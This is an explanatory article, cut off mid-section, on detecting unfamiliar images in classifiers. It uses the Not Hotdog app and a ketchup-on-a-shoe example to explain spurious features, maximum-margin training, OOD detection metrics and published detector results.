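# Detecting unfamiliar images with epistemic uncertainty: the Not Hotdog app and the unseen-ingredient problem

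## The Not Hotdog app and photos unlike its training data

An image classifier is a program that takes a photo and returns one label from a fixed list. Developers build one by running many labelled photos through a neural network and adjusting the network until its output matches the labels. The list does not grow after training, so if a photo shows something that was in none of the training photos, the classifier still returns one of the existing labels, often with a high probability.

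Researchers have proposed several ways to flag photos unlike a classifier's training data. One is to measure epistemic uncertainty, a model's uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, because a network should be uncertain about things its training never covered. Sometimes it isn't. Not Hotdog, a joke phone app from 2017, can serve as a simple illustration of this problem, but there seem to be no published tests of uncertainty estimates on the app itself, so the evidence has to come from other image classifiers.

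### A phone app with two answers

In May 2017 HBO's series *Silicon Valley* aired an episode about a start-up whose founders pitch their app as a Shazam for food, after the program that identifies songs from recordings, but the app recognises only hot dogs. VICE (2017) reported that iPhone owners could download a working version for free less than twelve hours after the episode aired. According to TheWrap's *New ‘Silicon Valley’ App Tells You if You’re Eating a Hot Dog*, SeeFood Technologies Inc., an offshoot of HBO, published it. An Android version was available by 26 June, when Android Authority's *You can actually use the Not Hotdog app from Silicon Valley* (2017) appeared. The Emmys' *Silicon Valley* page lists a 2018 nomination for interactive media with Not Hotdog in its title.

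The user photographed something and the app returned "hotdog" or "not hotdog". Reporters tried it on things they had at home. In Engadget's *The ridiculous Not Hotdog app from 'Silicon Valley' is real* (2017), the app correctly rejected a cigarette lighter, an acorn squash and, more impressively, a bratwurst held at the same angle as the hot dog in the app's own picture. The reporter for SFist (2017) took an item off a shelf, and the app misclassified it on the first try. The photo's file name contains the word "sriracha", which suggests but doesn't confirm that the item was the red chilli sauce.

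The complaint about ketchup comes from an undated forum thread, *Dealing With Uncertainty and Out-Of-Class Predictions?*, on the site of fast.ai, an online deep-learning course. One participant listed takeaways from a write-up of how the app came about. One was that the app "still fails in horrible and/or subtle ways", and another was "If there's ketchup, it's a hotdog". The ketchup line doesn't include how many ketchup photos the app got wrong or what else was in them. The anecdote is plausible, but readers can't estimate an error rate from it.

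The Not Hotdog app's developer had taken the same fast.ai course and thanked the teachers in a forum post, *How HBO Silicon Valley built “Not Hotdog”*. O'Reilly's *“Not hotdog” vs. mission-critical AI applications for the enterprise* recounts that the team trained the network on one laptop with a separate graphics card, using 3,000 photos of hot dogs and 147,000 photos of other things. Training took 80 hours and went through the photos 240 times. The team then shipped the network to run on users' phones, with no process for retraining it on its mistakes. Only 2% of the photos showed hot dogs, so a program that always answered "not hotdog" would have been right on 98% of them.

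The network was a variant of MobileNets, a family of small networks for phones, and its code is public. timanglade, the developer's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, published it under the name DeepDog. A stack of convolutional layers (small filters that slide across the picture and respond to local patterns) turns the photo into a set of feature maps. An averaging step then reduces each map to one number for the whole frame. The final layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers, and this raw score is the logit, z. The last operation converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

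p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The app can treat p as the probability of "hotdog". A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02. p is the network's only output, so it has no separate output for "I do not know", and 0.5 is a poor substitute for one. A sausage half hidden in a bread roll might get 0.5 because the visible evidence points both ways, while a photo of something entirely new could get any value between 0 and 1. Training pushed the output towards 1 for hot dogs and towards 0 for everything else, and no training photo was labelled "unfamiliar".

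### Unseen features, unseen combinations, unseen objects

Someone who blames an error on an ingredient missing from the training data could mean several different things, and they call for different remedies.

An unseen feature is something visible in the photo that appeared in no training image. For example, suppose all the training buns were brown or white, and the app is shown a hot dog in a black squid-ink bun. The right label is still "hotdog", but a large part of the picture is new. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) uses the term unseen data shift for cases where an attribute value with no training examples appears in use. *Change is Hard* (2023) calls the same problem attribute generalization and describes it as harder than the paper's other basic types of shift but more common in real data.

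An unseen combination, such as ketchup on a shoe, puts familiar parts together in a new way. The training photos very probably included ketchup, and with 147,000 pictures of things other than hot dogs they may well have included shoes, but probably not a shoe with ketchup on it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a toy example in which the training set holds only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while at test time any colour can go with any shape. A red heart then combines a familiar colour with a familiar shape. Both rules fit every training example, so the data also don't show whether "square" means four-sided or red. Colour in that toy set is a spurious feature, one that goes with a label in training without making it true, and ketchup may have played the same part for the app.

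A little notation separates the squid-ink bun from the ketchup shoe. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* factors the joint distribution of a label and an attribute into two terms, how common the attribute is and how the label depends on it:

p(label, attribute) = p(attribute) × p(label | attribute)

The black bun changes the first term, which is zero in training and above zero in use. The ketchup shoe can leave the first term unchanged, because ketchup was already in the training photos. It changes the second term, because ketchup presumably almost always appeared with a hot dog in training but doesn't in users' photos. A check that searched the ketchup shoe photo for unfamiliar parts would therefore find none.

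Collecting a photo of every pairing is impractical. Twenty condiments and a thousand household objects make 20,000 pairs, even before varying the lighting or adding a third object. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that many plausible pairs of attribute and object occur rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In that paper's controlled experiments, models handled new combinations better after training on more varied images, but not after training on more images of the same kind. Better network designs have not solved the problem either. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to measure the difficulty and still describe predicting unknown combinations of known concepts as a key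 open challenge.

An unseen object is a kind of thing that doesn't appear in the training photos. A theremin would probably qualify. Most research on unfamiliar images is about this case, but it fits Not Hotdog less well than one might expect.

### The shoe has a correct label

A classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, has no correct label for a photo of an apple. The best outcome is for it to detect that the photo does not belong and decline to label it. Not Hotdog does have a correct label for a shoe with ketchup on it, because "not hotdog" covers everything except hot dogs. If the app returns "hotdog" for the shoe, it has failed to detect an unfamiliar input, and it has also failed at its ordinary task of generalising from 147,000 examples of "not hotdog" to a new one.

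The second failure occurs because "not hotdog" images have no common appearance, and any sample of them leaves out nearly everything the class could contain. Participants in the fast.ai thread had met the same problem in other tasks. One was sorting pictures of sound recordings into animal calls and "nothing", and found this very hard because the "nothing" files had so little in common. The same person guessed that telling teddy bears from grizzlies would be easier than telling bears from everything else.

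A not-hotdog app could also be built as an anomaly detector. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), uses a "not-hotdog detector" as an example. The developer defines hot dogs as the normal class, and the system rejects whatever deviates from it, such as steak, rice, a cat or a dog. Such a system would label the shoe "not hotdog" by detecting that it is unlike the known hot dogs. The actual app instead learned a boundary between photos of hot dogs and photos of other things, so it could put an unfamiliar object in either class.

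If the app correctly returns "not hotdog" for a theremin, a warning that theremins are unfamiliar is accurate but mostly a nuisance. The user would want a warning for the ketchup shoe, which is also unfamiliar but which the app misclassifies.

### In and out of distribution

Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one, such as a source that shows a kind of object absent from training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a source is OOD if almost all of its probability falls in a region where the training source has almost none. Their example is a photo of a car when the training data is a collection of labelled animals. By that standard, the photos users submit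 to Not Hotdog are not OOD as a whole, since many of them look like the training set, but some subsets, such as photos of ketchup shoes, could be.

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, like the apple shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Here the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), does not.

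Most research on OOD detection aims to detect only semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, since a classifier ought to recognise it as a dog anyway. Yang and colleagues report the same convention but allow exceptions, such as medical imaging, where a cautious developer may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data. "Hotdog" and "not hotdog" together cover every possible photo, so Not Hotdog can never encounter a new class. Under the convention, the ketchup shoe is therefore a case of covariate shift, and the app should classify it correctly. The broader definition of OOD, by source, suits the app better because it allows a photo to have a correct label and still be unlike anything in training.

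Hodge and colleagues distinguish what a system's training covers from its operational design domain, the range of conditions its makers intend it to handle. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain, while a rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. Not Hotdog offered a verdict on any object a user pointed the camera at, so its domain included practically everything. Its unfamiliar photos were therefore all like the rare European sign, inside the domain but not covered by the training data.

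OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they do not. If hot dogs are the known class, Engadget's bratwurst is near-OOD and the lighter is far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD photos from two other collections of everyday objects, and far-OOD images from digits, textures and scenery. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) describes near-OOD images as introducing only new classes, and far-OOD images as introducing new classes along with a marked change in appearance. For ImageNet, however, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the test sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors.

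According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the detectors of the time relied mostly on covariate shift, or changes in appearance, even though their purpose was to find new classes. They did well on far-OOD images as a result. Their performance dropped sharply on near-OOD images, especially when the familiar test images came in an altered style, which the detectors could mistake for new classes. A high score on far-OOD images is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a near-OOD image such as a bratwurst.

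### Scoring a detector

A detector of unfamiliar images combines a scoring function S(x), which gives higher scores to more unfamiliar inputs, with a threshold λ. It flags an input if S(x) is at least λ and accepts it otherwise. Every detection method, including epistemic uncertainty, is a way to compute S. The choice of λ depends on how many false alarms the user will tolerate.

Researchers usually compare detectors with two metrics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. FPR95, for which lower is better, is the false positive rate, or the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, when the threshold λ is set so that it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

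Suppose a detector gives 20 familiar photos the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives five unfamiliar photos the scores 8.5, 17.5, 25, 30 and 40. Pairing each familiar photo with each unfamiliar one makes 100 pairs. The photo at 8.5 scores higher than eight familiar photos, the one at 17.5 scores higher than seventeen, and the other three score higher than all twenty. The unfamiliar photo therefore scores higher in 8 + 17 + 60 = 85 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. For FPR95, set the threshold at 19.5, which accepts 19 of the 20 familiar photos, or 95%. Two of the five unfamiliar photos also fall below the threshold, so the FPR95 is 40%, even though the AUROC sounds respectable.

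Papers differ in which inputs they treat as positives. Zhang and colleagues use the OOD inputs, so their false positive rate is the share of familiar images that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching 95% of the five unfamiliar photos means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 8.5. The detector then flags the familiar photos scoring 9 to 20, which gives a false positive rate of 60%, compared with 40% under the other convention. AUROC is the same under both.

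Neither figure depends on how common unfamiliar photos are, but the share of flags a user sees that are correct does. If the same detector, with the threshold at 19.5, processes 10,000 photos of which 100 are unfamiliar, it flags 60 of the unfamiliar photos and 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. About one flag in nine is therefore correct.

### The softmax baseline

The oldest standard choice for S needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. A classifier with several classes computes one logit per class and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

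p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

With two classes and logits z and 0, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid in Not Hotdog. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed taking the largest of the softmax probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability, and treating a low value as a warning that the prediction may be unreliable. The unfamiliarity score is 1 minus that maximum. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the method on two easily confused questions, whether the classifier's answer is wrong and whether the input comes from a different source than the training data.

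They did not claim that the probability means what it appears to mean. The exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences between logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67, and raising its logit to 5 lifts that to 0.98. Their networks therefore produced high probabilities for images that had no correct label. The table gives some of their results for classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

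| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean top probability on the unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photos of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photos of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |

When given pure noise, the digit classifier assigned its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the probability still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. It is therefore fairly good for ranking inputs, even though it is a bad measure of confidence on its own.

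That result bears on an exchange in the fast.ai thread, which was started by someone whose bear classifier had returned a species of bear for a photo of a desk. They wondered about returning "unknown" whenever no probability passed 95%. A reply predicted that this would fail because the classifier would often label pizzas as bears with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figures support that prediction for a cut-off picked in advance, but they also suggest that a cut-off tuned on real examples would catch a good share of the pizzas. Inputs that more closely resemble the training data are harder to detect. In one of their language experiments, a network trained on newspaper text to label parts of speech had an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against blog posts, which read more like newspaper prose.

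Most later detectors are compared against the baseline, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues described it in 2025 as still widely used. But an app with one output, p, gives it very little information. The top probability is the larger of p and 1 − p, so the unfamiliarity score is the smaller of the two, which measures only how close p is to 0.5. If a real hot dog and a shoe with ketchup on it both get 0.97, both photos score 0.03, and no threshold can separate them.

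## How ketchup alone can produce a confident "hotdog"

A classifier can label all its training photos correctly and still give a shoe with ketchup on it almost the same output as a real hot dog. Even a model with only two features can do this, without a bug or bad luck in training.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose the network's earlier layers reduce each photo to two numbers: s, which is 1 if the photo shows a sausage in a bun and 0 if not, and k, which is 3 if it shows ketchup and 0 if not. Ketchup gets the larger number because a small filter can easily detect a patch of bright red, while sausages in buns vary in shape, angle and lighting. Suppose also that every hot dog in the training set has ketchup and nothing else does. Every hot dog photo is then the point (s, k) = (1, 3), and every other photo is (0, 0). This is an extreme case, since the app's real training photos were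 surely more varied.

The final layer computes a logit from two weights and a bias:

z = w_s·s + w_k·k + b

Infinitely many choices of weights label all the training photos correctly. With a bias of −1, for example, weights of (2, 0) count only the sausage, and weights of (0, 0.67) count only the ketchup. Both rules give the hot dogs a logit of +1 and the other training photos −1. Networks trained separately might learn different rules, which would show up as disagreement in an ensemble, but they might also all learn the ketchup rule.

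The standard training procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when some linear rule separates the classes perfectly, a linear classifier trained this way converges to the maximum-margin rule, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The proof doesn't cover deep networks in general, but the final layer of the Not Hotdog app is a linear classifier of this kind.

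To find the maximum-margin rule, look for the smallest weights that give every hot dog a logit of at least +1 and every other photo a logit of at most −1:

minimise w_s² + w_k², subject to w_s + 3w_k + b ≥ 1 and b ≤ −1

The bias can be at most −1, so w_s + 3w_k has to be at least 2. The smallest weights that reach 2 are in the ratio 1 to 3, which gives

z = 0.2s + 0.6k − 1

The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training photo, is 1 divided by the length of the weight vector. It is 0.5 for the sausage-only rule, 1.5 for the ketchup-only rule and 1.58 for this one. Sausage alone could get every label right, but using both features widens the margin. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) makes the same point about maximum-margin classifiers in general.

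| Photo | s | k | Logit | Probability of "hotdog" | Logit × 5 | Probability of "hotdog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog with ketchup | 1 | 3 | +1 | 0.731 | +5 | 0.993 |
| Shoe with ketchup | 0 | 3 | +0.8 | 0.690 | +4 | 0.982 |
| Hot dog without ketchup | 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.310 | −4 | 0.018 |
| Shoe without ketchup | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | −5 | 0.007 |

The rule gets both new combinations wrong. In a photo of a real hot dog, ketchup adds 1.8 to the logit and the sausage adds 0.2. Ketchup adds nine times as much, although it is only three times as strong, because the stronger feature also gets the larger weight.

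The last two columns show the effect of longer training. Once every training photo is on the correct side of the boundary, gradient descent can still reduce the error by making all the logits larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as a phase in which the weights mostly grow while their direction slowly settles. Multiplying every logit by 5 leaves all four answers unchanged but raises the ketchup shoe's "hotdog" probability from 0.690 to 0.982.

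Under the softmax baseline, the shoe's unfamiliarity score is 0.018 and the hot dog's is 0.007, so a threshold between the two would still catch this shoe, but it would miss a shoe with more ketchup. If the ketchup has strength 4, the enlarged logit is 7 and the probability is 0.999, so the baseline rates the shoe as more familiar than any photo in the training set.

Much of this depends on the relative strength of the two features. If ketchup had strength 1, the weights would be (1, 1) and the shoe's logit would be exactly 0. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the maximum-margin rule favours directions in which the training data vary a lot. The paper's remedy, whitening, removes correlations between features and rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening helped a great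 deal in simulations where the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. It would not help in the ketchup example, because sausage and ketchup always occur together there, so the data vary in only one direction.

### Adding counterexamples

Adding plain hot dogs, (1, 0), to the training set changes the maximum-margin rule to weights (2, 0) and bias −1, so ketchup no longer affects the logit. The shoe's enlarged logit drops from +4 to −5, and its probability of "hotdog" to 0.007. Adding ketchup on other objects instead, (0, 3) with the label "not hotdog", produces the same rule. In theory, one photo of either kind is enough, because the margin depends only on the training examples closest to the boundary.

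In real photos, ketchup can hide most of the sausage. Suppose the training set includes plain hot dogs but also some of these hidden ones, represented as (0.2, 3). The rule now has to use ketchup to classify the hidden sausages correctly. Its weights become (2, 0.53), and the shoe's logit returns to +0.6, which gives a probability of 0.953 after multiplying the logit by 5. Photos of ketchup on other objects work better here than plain hot dogs. Adding them brings the ketchup weight back to zero because they are direct counterexamples to the idea that ketchup means hot dog.

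But a network can also get around a contradiction by memorising it. Go back to the original training set and add one photo of ketchup on a shoe. Give that shoe some detail that no other photo has, such as an odd pattern on the laces, and let the detail have strength 3. The maximum-margin rule now puts a negative weight on the laces and keeps most of its weight on ketchup. It labels the training shoe correctly, but it gives ketchup on any other object a logit of +0.64, which is 0.960 after multiplying by 5. With n such photos, each with a detail of its own, the logit for ketchup on a new object is

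z = 18 / (n + 10) − 1

This reaches zero at n = 8, so the answer changes to "not hotdog" only at the ninth photo. The exact number depends on the strengths chosen here, but weaker memorable details generally take fewer counterexamples to overcome.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of this experiment in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 features. One feature always matched the label. Another matched it in only 90% of the examples but was ten times as strong, and the rest were noise. The classifier got every training example right. In the test data, the strong feature matched the label only 10% of the time, and accuracy fell below 40%, worse than guessing. The classifier had used the strong feature for most of the training examples and fitted the remaining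 tenth or so with noise, even though the feature that always matched the label would have given perfect accuracy on both sets.

Training favours the spurious feature more strongly when the true feature is noisy. According to *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), a classifier that relies on a noisy true feature has to memorise a constant share of the whole training set, while one that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority of examples that contradict it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same process during training. Once the spurious feature has made the classifier confident and correct on the majority of examples, those examples produce almost no error, so little is left to push the weights towards the true feature.

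### Hummingbirds and bird feeders

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found many errors of this type in real classifiers trained on ImageNet. They examined all 1,000 classes and identified 322 spurious features in 233 of them. They then looked for real photos that showed only the spurious feature. Four classifiers labelled bird feeders and red flowers as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. The classifiers also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the classes.

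A feeder was clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training photos and partly visible in another 15%. Many of the photos were therefore the equivalent of plain hot dogs, yet the classifiers still learned to use the feeder as a cue. Hummingbird feeders appeared in no other class, so the training set had no equivalent of ketchup on other objects. That fits the example with the hidden sausages, though it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same.

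Neuhaus and colleagues also measured how well a network's probability for a class separates real members of that class from photos with only the spurious feature. They used 75 such photos for each of 100 features. The average AUROC was 0.63 for a network trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, and between 0.80 and 0.88 for three ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. Two networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders have their own class, reached 0.93 and 0.94. The photos are harder than a random sample because each had to fool at least two of four classifiers to be included.

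Accuracy on ordinary test photos doesn't reveal this problem. If feeders without hummingbirds are missing from the training set, they are probably also missing from a test set that comes from the same source.

### Spurious OOD inputs

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) explains in general terms why detectors miss such photos. It divides an image's content into invariant features, such as a duck's beak, which determine the label, and environmental features, such as the water around the duck, which only tend to accompany the label. A spurious OOD input has the environmental features of the training data but none of the invariant ones, and its true label is not on the classifier's list. A photo of a boat on water is a spurious OOD input for a classifier whose only labels are "waterbird" and "landbird". The ketchup shoe fits this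 description except that its true label, "not hotdog", is on the app's list.

Their Theorem 1 states that a spurious OOD input can get any level of confidence. It assumes that:

- there are two classes, and both kinds of features follow Gaussian distributions whose averages change sign with the label;
- the training data come from several environments, which differ in the average and spread of the environmental features;
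- there are no more environments than environmental features, and no environment's average is a weighted sum of the others.

Under these assumptions there is always some combination of the environmental features, written p·z_e, whose best weight 2β is the same in every training environment. Looking for rules that hold across environments therefore doesn't rule it out. If the rest of the input carries no information about the label, the classifier's output is

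P(y = 1) = σ(2β p·z_e + log(η / (1 − η)))

where σ is the sigmoid function and η is the share of training examples in class 1. To get a confidence of c, an input needs

p·z_e = (1 / 2β) · log(c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c)))

With equal classes and β = 1, that is 2.30 for 99% confidence and 3.45 for 99.9%. By the same calculation, with the logits multiplied by 5, a shoe gets 99.9% confidence for "hotdog" when the ketchup has strength 3.97.

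The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. How common they are depends on how cleanly the spurious feature separates the classes in training. Suppose the classes are equally common and the average of p·z_e in class 1 is 1.52 standard deviations above zero. Then an input with the class 1 average of the spurious feature already gets 99% confidence. If the classes are less separated, an input needs an above-average amount of the feature to reach the same confidence.

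### Waterbirds and bald men

Ming and colleagues also tested this on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that place waterbirds and landbirds in front of water or land. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, with four training runs per setting. The share r of birds with the matching background was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The spurious OOD images were photos of land and water without birds. They detected OOD images with the energy score, which is computed from the logits and usually does somewhat better than the softmax baseline.

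The FPR95 on the birdless scenes was 59.89% at r = 0.5, 74.22% at r = 0.7 and 74.39% at r = 0.9. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

The increase is less certain than it looks, because the standard deviation across runs was about 12 points in each setting. A test with coloured digits shows the trend more clearly, with FPR95 rising from 5% to 14% to 30% as the correlation between digit and colour increased. Spurious correlation is only part of the problem, since the detector still missed most of the scenes at r = 0.5, where the background carries no information about the bird. The visual similarity between lakes with and without ducks likely contributes too.

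The classifier's labels for these images are better evidence that it was using the background. On average, it labelled 93.9% of water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of land scenes as landbirds.

The other main experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The network learned to tell grey hair from other hair colours, and 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men. The spurious OOD images were photos of bald men, and the network labelled 86.5% of them as having grey hair. This case resembles the ketchup shoe more than the birdless lake does, because "not grey" is arguably the correct answer for a bald man.

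Detectors can also use the network's internal features instead of its output. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from the average of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training data. The Gram score compares the correlations between an image's features with those in the training data. The table gives the FPR95 of four detectors on Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and on CelebA. The ordinary OOD images are house numbers and scenes with neither the invariant nor the environmental features.

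| Detector | Waterbirds, spurious OOD | Waterbirds, ordinary OOD | CelebA, spurious OOD | CelebA, ordinary OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| Energy score | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis score | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |
| Gram score | 58.3% | 0.7% | 81.2% | 3.1% |

The feature-based scores almost solve ordinary OOD detection here but still miss most of the spurious OOD images. They did much better on the coloured digits, where the Gram score missed only 4%. Ming and colleagues also tried five training methods meant to make a network ignore the environment. The best reduced the FPR95 on spurious OOD images by about three points on both datasets.

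### Newer detectors

Those results are from 2021, and detectors have improved since. Regmi tested about 30 detectors on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (2024). Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues compared 12 on five datasets in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The three papers' findings differ on how much feature-based scores help. AUROC is better than false-positive rates for comparing the papers, because Regmi counts false positives under the opposite convention from Ming and colleagues.

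| AUROC on spurious OOD images | Waterbirds, softmax | Waterbirds, Mahalanobis | CelebA, softmax | CelebA, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Regmi | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The Mahalanobis score beats the softmax baseline in two of the papers and loses to it in the other. Differences in training may explain some of this. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on Waterbirds generally made spurious OOD images harder to detect, especially with feature-based scores. The strength of the correlation also differed between the papers. A detector's good result on one version of Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another.

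UrbanCars, one of the datasets Zohrabi and colleagues included, is probably the most like the ketchup shoe. Its classes are city cars and country cars, and each usually appears with a typical background and second object. The spurious OOD images show the background, with or without the object, but no car. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.385 on them, so it usually ranked an image without a car as more familiar than an image with one. This can happen when the classifier is confident about anything in the usual context and unsure about real cars in unusual places. In the ketchup example, the classifier would be unsure about hot dogs without ketchup.

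Some newer methods do much better. Zohrabi and colleagues' detector divides each class into typical and atypical groups and measures the distance to the nearest group. It scored 0.974 on UrbanCars and 0.988 on Waterbirds. On the bald men it scored only 0.616, which was still the best of the 12, though CelebA's labels are known to contain errors. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) instead compares the combination of objects in an image with the combinations in the training data. That seems to suit a shoe with ketchup on it, where only the combination is new.

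An ingredient that appears in none of the training photos is a different case. If the two-feature classifier also had a feature for blue sauce, and that feature were 0 in every training photo, gradient descent would never change its weight. If the weight started at zero, blue sauce would have no effect on the output. Deep networks are more complicated, because the same filters respond to many things. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to classify skin lesions using images without ink marks, then tested 40 detectors on images with ink. Most detectors did better when the ink was similar in colour to the lesions. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points. By analogy, a hot dog classifier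 might be more likely to flag an unfamiliar red sauce than an unfamiliar blue one, but nobody seems to have tested this on food.

### A hobby replica of the app

Eric Spencer's hobby project, also called *Not Hotdog* and online by August 2026, is the closest thing to a test on the app's own task. It uses a very small network of the same general design, with about 136,000 parameters and a single output logit. Spencer kept several kinds of food, and dachshunds, out of the training data and then tested the network on them.

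| Held-out images | Correct |
|---|---|
| Dachshund | 40 of 40 |
| Bratwurst | 34 of 40 |
| Empty hot dog bun | 31 of 40 |
| Corn dog | 8 of 10 |
| Sausage roll | 6 of 6 |
| Chili dog | 3 of 12 |
| Hot dog in an unusual setting | 0 of 2 |

The recall figure on the page implies that chili dogs count as hot dogs, so the network missed 9 of the 12, possibly because chili covers the sausage and leaves few of the cues the network learned. The empty buns are closer to the ketchup problem, because a bun usually goes with a hot dog but isn't one. The network labelled 9 of the 40 empty buns as hot dogs. It also labelled 6 of the 40 bratwursts as hot dogs, and some of the bratwursts may have been in buns.

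These samples are small. The network got 3 of 12 chili dogs right, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from about 9% to 53%, and the difference between buns and bratwursts could easily be chance. It classified 81.3% of the 150 held-out images correctly, while always answering "not hotdog" would have been right on 90.7%. Spencer didn't publish the probabilities for individual photos, so we can't tell whether the network was confident about the buns or close to 0.5. None of the photos showed ketchup on its own.

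## What epistemic uncertainty measures and why it should rise

If a hot dog classifier returns 0.5 for a photo, more training data might resolve the uncertainty, or it might not help at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone about to toss a fair coin should give heads and tails 50% each. Someone who speaks no Swahili might also give 50% each to "head" and "tail" as translations of "kichwa". That person can learn from a dictionary that the word means "head", but no amount of study will predict how the coin lands.

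Uncertainty about a coin flip is aleatoric, because it would remain even for someone who knew the right model. Uncertainty about the meaning of a Swahili word is epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which model is right, and suitable further data could reduce it. For a hot dog classifier, a photo of a foil package is like the coin flip. If half of all such packages hold hot dogs, a million more labelled photos would only confirm that the probability is 50%. A photo of a shoe with ketchup on it is like the Swahili word, since it has a definite label that the classifier could learn from a few labelled examples.

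Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setup. For an app that must answer from one photo, uncertainty about what is inside the foil counts as aleatoric. A second photo, taken after someone opens the foil, would show the contents. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes that overlap when the model has one feature and separate when it has two, so an extra input can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

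A single output probability doesn't show whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. A coin known to be fair has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin whose bias could be anything, after averaging over the possible biases. Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart requires the individual predictions of several models that all fit the training data, not just their average.

### Splitting entropy into two parts

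The usual measure of a prediction's uncertainty is its entropy. For two labels with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

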